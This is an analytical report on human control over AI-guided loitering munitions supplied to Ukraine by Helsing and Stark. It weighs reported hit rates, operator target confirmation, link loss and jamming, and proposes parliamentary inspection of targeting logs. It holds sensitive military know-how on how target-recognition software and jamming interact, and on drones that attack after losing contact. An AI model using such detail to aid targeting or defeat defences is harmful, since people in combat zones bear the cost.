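The Bundeswehr has good reasons not to publish these records. An enemy could use the images to work out the distance at which the software recognises a howitzer and the kind of netting that makes it fail. The confidence scores would help them design decoys, and the link failures would show where jamming works.

Inspectors with security clearance could read the secret records and publish totals. In an invented example, an annual report states that operators received 400 proposed targets, refused 52 and approved 31 in under two seconds. They tried to cancel 14 attacks and succeeded in six, and three of the targets later turned out to be wrong. The public would learn whether operators ever refuse a target and how often cancelling works, but not where any attack took place. Some totals could still help an enemy, since eight failed cancellations suggest effective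 jamming. The inspectors could publish these later or only as a range.

Germany already has a similar arrangement for its intelligence services. A small parliamentary panel oversees them in secret and publishes figures on their telephone and internet surveillance. Parliament also has a commissioner for the armed forces, whose duties include protecting soldiers' basic rights and the principles of Innere Führung. The commissioner reports to the Bundestag every year and can demand files from the defence ministry, which may refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy. This office would be a suitable one to take up the case of an operator who has to approve ten targets a minute. But it would need engineers who can test software and read logs, and the ministry would have to agree not to withhold the logs on grounds of secrecy.

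Inspection could also encourage the quick approvals it is meant to expose. A detailed log records every hesitation of a named soldier, and operators may rush if superiors use it to criticise slow ones. The Bundeswehr would need rules that limit such use while still allowing investigations after a wrong attack.

While Germany is at peace, its records will come from exercises like the one in Lithuania. These records contain no real enemy targets and are less sensitive, so the ministry could let inspectors publish totals from them before it places the series orders.

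## What has been observed in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers use the HF-1, the HX-2 and the Virtus in combat. Public information about this use comes from company statements, leaked documents and interviews with soldiers. Most of it concerns whether the drones fly and hit their targets, and only a few passages describe what the operator decides. The date of each account matters because the manufacturers kept changing the drones. The source's closeness to the fighting also matters.

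### The HF-1 in 2025

One of the earliest accounts comes from Helsing, which told Bloomberg in April 2025 of cases in which an HF-1 had destroyed equipment after losing its video connection. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* retells this as "the drone itself captured and hit the target". This could mean that the software finished an attack the operator had approved before the video was lost, or that the drone picked a target itself afterwards, when nobody could see it. Three months later Brünjes said that an HX-2 turns back if it loses contact before approval, but this does not show what the earlier HF-1s did.

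According to company figures reported in Calibre Defence, Helsing had delivered 1,950 HF-1s by July 2025, and Ukraine had used "several hundred" of them. Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine's defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions* quotes Brünjes as saying that just over 2,000 more were to come. Helsing showed journalists videos of hits on stationary and moving targets. A company naturally shows its successes, and footage of an impact cannot show who selected the target or how carefully.

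The HF-1's record is relevant to the German purchase because the HX-2 uses the same software. Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* reports that the HX-2 was in Ukraine for qualification that July, and that Brünjes expected this to take only a few more weeks.

### The defence ministry's presentation

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on an internal German presentation that was much less favourable. According to Kutielieva and Balachuk's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, a unit under General Gunter Schneider, head of the armed forces department in the defence ministry, had compiled it by 20 November 2025. The unit was reporting on events at a distance, but Bloomberg also spoke to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones had performed, according to Kyiv Post's summary.

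According to the presentation, about 40 percent of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukrainian stock. Helsing had supplied roughly half of the 4,000 in the contract, so this was about 800 drones. In front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, only 25 percent of the HX-2s launched. Outsiders cannot judge how reliable that percentage is without the number of attempts. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult, and three said jamming near the front cut the link between drone and operator.

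The most important finding for human control is that Helsing's drones were missing planned AI software. Both Helsing models were meant to have three AI functions: guidance during the main part of the flight, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance. Retellings of Bloomberg's article differ on how many were missing. Kyiv Post writes that the drones "lacked all the AI components necessary", while UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that not all of the functions were present.

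Each missing function would leave more work for the operator, and a drone without any of the three is a remote-controlled aircraft. Its operator has very close control, but only because the drone cannot operate any other way. Flights with such drones are therefore not evidence of human control over the finished design, in which software does the searching and the final steering.

The milder version fits Helsing's statements better. If some HF-1s hit their targets after losing the video connection, as the company told Bloomberg in April, those drones had some form of terminal guidance. Different batches may also have carried different software.

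Helsing replied that it did not know the presentation, and it rejected several of Bloomberg's findings, including the high failure rate at launch. In a press statement on the day of the article, Helsing (2026) said that the front-line tests had succeeded, that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for use at the front, and that the unit that tested it had requested over 1,000 more. It added that more than six Ukrainian units wanted to order the drone and that it was delivering several hundred a month. The Defense Post reported the request for 1,000 drones as orders, a stronger claim than Helsing made.

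A spokeswoman for the German defence ministry said that its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Helsing likewise called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified". This is a good reason not to treat the presentation as the ministry's official view, but the spokeswoman did not say that its figures were wrong. Helsing's press statement does not mention the missing AI functions. Ukraine declined to comment on classified information.

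### Fourteen flights and a camera without zoom

Nine days after Bloomberg's report, the German newspaper *Welt* published results from closer to the front. According to Militarnyi's *WELT*, the newspaper had a Ukrainian document, submitted to the German defence ministry, in which the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 uses. With so few uses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true hit rate is wide, from about 13 to 65 percent.

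Militarnyi attributes the failures to unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets and an awkward touch control that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* adds that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly the drones dangerously close to a target to identify it and lost more of them on the way. Defence officials and company representatives replied that the results came from an earlier configuration and that upgrades would improve them.

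These defects directly affect human approval, because an operator can judge little from a picture that freezes or shows a howitzer as a few grey dots. The crews in the document flew closer and lost drones as a result. They may have wanted to be sure what they were attacking, or the software may have needed a larger image to lock on. Either way, they identified targets late in the flight, when they had little time left to change their minds.

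*Welt* also interviewed a Ukrainian soldier whom it calls Jura. IMI, which opposed the German purchase, quotes the passage on his unit's results. About 40 percent of missions ended in a hit or near-hit. Nearly a fifth of the drones crashed at launch or disappeared in flight because of jamming or technical defects. About 15 percent failed because of either Russian fire or a malfunction in target tracking.

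The last two figures suggest which software the drones had. Jura's unit probably had at least part of the terminal guidance, because the tracking function malfunctioned on some of its drones. It would be useful to know where those drones came down, since a drone that loses its target after approval may hit something the operator never approved. Some of the drones lost to jamming cannot have turned back the way Helsing says an HX-2 does, and may have lacked the navigation software needed to return.

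Helsing employees later accompanied the unit to the front. According to IMI's account of the article, several drones again crashed right after launch, and others lost their connection after a short distance. Jura said the developers described the experience as something like a cold shower.

### A crew near Pokrovsk

The fullest independent account of an HX-2 crew is DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (3 July 2026). A reporter joined the crew near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, where the Russian army was advancing. A photograph with the article dates the crew's testing to March.

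The crew had four members. A technician and an electrician attached the wings and handled the launch, repeatedly checking a detector for Russian drones. A pilot and a navigator worked in a shelter with laptops and monitors. The pilot, who commanded the crew under the call sign Black, said their task was to destroy Russian supply routes. The crew had chosen a day with clear weather, then waited several hours for the order to launch. A superior therefore took part in the decision to send the drone, but DW does not report what that person knew about a target.

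The motor did not start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, after trouble connecting to its ground station. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, said this connection fault occurs occasionally with this type of drone. Then clouds moved in, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew had to abort the mission. DW does not explain the navigation problem, but the clouds may have caused it by hiding the ground, which the HX-2's software has to compare with its map.

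On the next mission the crew hit a truck. The reporter was no longer there, but the soldiers showed a video from a reconnaissance drone. They attributed the success to better weather.

Black said reconnaissance drone pilots normally show the crew where to fly. But the HX-2 "can independently identify targets", he said, although it cannot yet tell whether a target has already been destroyed. DW adds that once the pilot confirms the target the AI selected, the drone continues by itself.

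In this crew's practice, a person approves the target before the attack, which matches Köhler's description of the designed sequence. The account comes from a visit to a crew that openly criticised other aspects of the drone, and it supports the companies' central claim more strongly than any press release does.

However, the reporter probably never saw this happen, because the only flight DW describes from the scene ended before an attack. A reconnaissance video shows a burning truck, but not what the pilot looked at or pressed beforehand. DW does not report how long the pilot takes, how often the pilot refuses a target, or what the drone does if the link fails before or after confirmation. The aborted mission shows that a crew can give up a flight, but not that it can stop an attack after approving it.

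Black's remark about destroyed targets concerns a specific error that a person has to catch. Supply routes near the front are lined with wrecks, and software that recognises the shape of a truck may propose attacking one that burned out last week. The attack would at best waste a drone, and at worst it might hit people recovering the wounded beside the wreck. A pilot who has followed the reconnaissance video may know that the truck is already destroyed, while one who sees only the HX-2's image might not. Ukraine therefore also has a military reason to keep the confirmation step, since without it drones could be wasted on wrecks.

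Black said that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. That contradicts the "full" jamming resistance Helsing promised when it unveiled the drone, unless jamming only matters before the target is confirmed. The crew knew of other shortcomings that it did not want to make public.

Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a basic assessment of their wartime performance, and that it was adapting the drone to Russian jamming. It did not answer a question in late April about the drone's current hit rate.

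Karpyuk was more positive about the older model. He said the HF-1 had also performed poorly at first, but that Helsing responded to criticism and the drone later hit more than 50 percent of its targets around Pokrovsk. He wanted to continue working with the HX-2. In April 2025, Bloomberg quoted a Ukrainian officer named Oleksandr Karpiuk complaining that Helsing charged €16,700 for a plywood drone, a price Brünjes disputed. If Karpyuk and Karpiuk are the same man, his praise carries more weight because he had earlier criticised the company.

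### Later success rates

Helsing has given a higher figure for the HX-2, telling the New York Times that about 70 percent of the drone's combat missions in Ukraine succeed, according to 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України*. The New York Times article appeared on 11 July 2026, eight days after DW published Helsing's reply that too few drones had flown for an assessment. That reply may have been some months old by then.

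DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises a film by the state-owned outlet UNITED24 Media in which soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade gave a rate of about 80 percent. The film crew accompanied the soldiers at the front. One strike destroyed a Russian rocket launcher parked far from its firing position. The soldiers use the drone and do not sell it, but a state that depends on German weapons has reason to show them working.

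| Published | Who gave the figure | Connection to the flights | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Ukrainian document, in Militarnyi's account of *Welt* | Official record, retold second-hand | HX-2: 5 hits in 14 uses |
| January 2026 | Jura, in the *Welt* passage that IMI quotes | Soldier in a unit that flew the drone | HX-2: about 40% hits or near-hits |
| July 2026 | Karpyuk, in DW | Senior sergeant of the unit | HF-1: more than 50% of targets |
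| July 2026 | Helsing, in 24 Канал's account of the New York Times | Manufacturer | HX-2: about 70% of missions |
| – | 59th Brigade, in DraftIDF's account of the film | Soldiers who flew the drone | HX-2: about 80% of launched drones |

The HX-2 may well have improved, but the table is weak evidence for it because the percentages measure different things, and one includes near-hits.

None of them measures human control either. A hit rate covers whatever the operator approved, so hitting the wrong truck counts as a success unless someone notices. A pilot who rightly refuses a target and brings the drone home may lower the rate. The 59th Brigade blamed faulty launches and severe signal loss for the 20 percent of missions without a hit. Taken literally, this leaves no missions in which an operator looked at the target and refused it. More likely, the soldiers gave a rough figure that didn't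 take refusals into account.

The film also describes the attack a little differently from DW. In DraftIDF's summary, the operator detects the target and locks on to it, and then the AI takes over. In DW's account, the AI selects the target and the pilot confirms it, which demands less thought than searching the picture for one. The HX-2 may offer both methods, or one of the summaries may be imprecise.

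Both accounts agree on what the drone does after the decision. According to DraftIDF, it continues towards the chosen target even if jamming cuts the link completely, and it may be able to follow a moving target. This fits Helsing's description of the design, but the summary does not identify a specific strike in which this happened. Janes had once inferred that an HX-2 without a link could also search for a target and attack it. The soldiers in these reports do not describe any such attack.

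More evidence has emerged that crews use the HX-2 regularly. Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Complaining About German HX-2 Drone Strikes* reports that a Russian channel published pictures of the drone in Ukraine in February 2026. In October, an unnamed defence industry source said that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the past year, according to *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026). Analysts at Defense Express, a Ukrainian military site, warned that this claim was hard to verify independently, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход*.

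If the source is right, there have now been enough cases in Ukraine to count how often pilots refuse a target. At Helsing's success rate of 70 percent, two thousand missions would mean about 1,400 successful attacks and, if other crews work like the one near Pokrovsk, at least as many confirmations.

### Virtus and Vector

There is less evidence about Stark's drone, the Virtus. Ukraine has used it since summer 2025, and it has hit several targets, according to Militarnyi's *German Companies TDW and STARK Successfully Test LION STRIKE 110 Warhead*. Stark supplied drones at its own expense and has not disclosed how many. It made changes after early shortcomings, which the reports do not specify. The reports also give no hit rate.

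The best-documented attack is still the first, shown in footage from Zaporizhzhia that Quantum Systems released in August 2025. Militarnyi's *Tested in Ukraine* reports that the Vector passed on the target's coordinates. According to Calibre Defence's more detailed description of the footage, the soldiers flew the Vector over a wood and saw the barrel of a hidden self-propelled howitzer sticking out. The squad then decided on its own to launch the Virtus, carried it to open ground and fitted a warhead suited to the target.

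In this case, people selected the target, and the soldiers who decided on the attack had access to the reconnaissance images themselves. They had closer control over target selection than an operator who receives only coordinates and a label. They also made the decision within one small group, without a second opinion from a headquarters, whereas the crew near Pokrovsk had to wait for an order.

The footage leaves the later part of the attack unclear. The Virtus cruises at 120 km/h, so it would need 15 minutes to reach a howitzer 30 km away. The published accounts do not mention whether anyone confirmed the target again at the end of that flight. This is the most important missing detail, because Stark calls manual confirmation an option. The Vector could have kept watching the howitzer during the flight, giving the squad a second view of it, but the accounts do not mention this either. The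 companies whose products appear in the footage also chose what to show.

### Wider Ukrainian practice

The German drones are a small part of Ukraine's drone war, in which most drones still need a pilot, as UAS Vision notes. But more automated weapons have become common. Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* cites a defence source who confirmed that Ukrainian forces used more than 10,000 of the American strike drones in three months of 2026. That is about 110 a day. The Hornet has an AI-enabled optical system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets".

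This description covers every stage at which the HX-2 involves an operator, but it describes what the system can do. It does not establish that Ukrainian crews let Hornets attack without approval. Crews might confirm each target, or they might approve only the area and type of target before launch. The number of Hornets is evidence that Ukraine relies on AI guidance on a large scale, but it does not show how much its soldiers supervise that guidance.

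Ukrainian practice also changes faster than outsiders can study it. In The Insider's *Germany plans to buy €536 worth of kamikaze drones*, military expert Mikhail Samus said that Ukrainian manufacturers modify their drones almost every week and can completely modernise a model within a month. He thought German start-ups were too slow for this and their drones were too expensive. Observations from March, such as DW's, may therefore describe software that crews no longer use.

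### Who sets the rules after the handover

Once Ukraine receives a drone, its commanders decide when soldiers may attack with it, and Ukraine is responsible under international law for how they use it. Germany pays for the drones, which gives it some influence over future deliveries. According to Bloomberg, Germany planned no further order until Ukraine expressed interest, but the reports do not mention any German condition about who must confirm a target.

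Ukraine's known requirements also concern performance. A source told Rozouvan, in *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development*, that one of Ukraine's main demands early in the cooperation was that drones withstand the jamming of satellite navigation. Helsing says that the HX-2 is approved for use at the front and appears in the army's central ordering system. This kind of approval allows units to obtain and fly the drone, but does not necessarily set how long they must look at a picture before they attack.

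Helsing keeps considerable practical power because it writes the software. In July 2025 Brünjes said that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition, but the crew near Pokrovsk described an HX-2 that identifies targets itself. Perhaps Brünjes only meant that the drone would need a person's approval before attacking a target it recognised. Otherwise Helsing, the Ukrainian command or the unit dropped a restriction within a year, and it is unclear from the reports which of them did.

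Helsing employees went to the front with Jura's unit, and Black's crew has a chat group with the company for technical support. This contact helps soldiers get faults repaired quickly and lets Helsing learn from real missions, but it also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a Helsing engineer advises a crew to change a setting and the drone then attacks the wrong vehicle, the pilot approved the target, but the company's advice may have contributed to the error.

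A dispute over Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX, shows how much a supplier can still decide. According to 24 Канал, SpaceX stopped its terminals from working on vehicles and aircraft moving faster than about 160 km/h. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that this in effect stopped Ukraine's fast interceptor drones from working. The HX-2 uses its own radio link, and Rozouvan's industry source praised it as "Starlink-free", saying this gives the user "complete control". The phrase resembles Helsing's promise of "full human control", but it refers to independence from SpaceX, and a drone that doesn't use Starlink could still attack without anyone's approval.

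Even the confirmation DW describes could have three different explanations. Helsing's software may be unable to start the attack without it, the Ukrainian command may require it, or Black's crew may simply work that way. In each case, an outside observer would see a pilot confirming a target on a screen.
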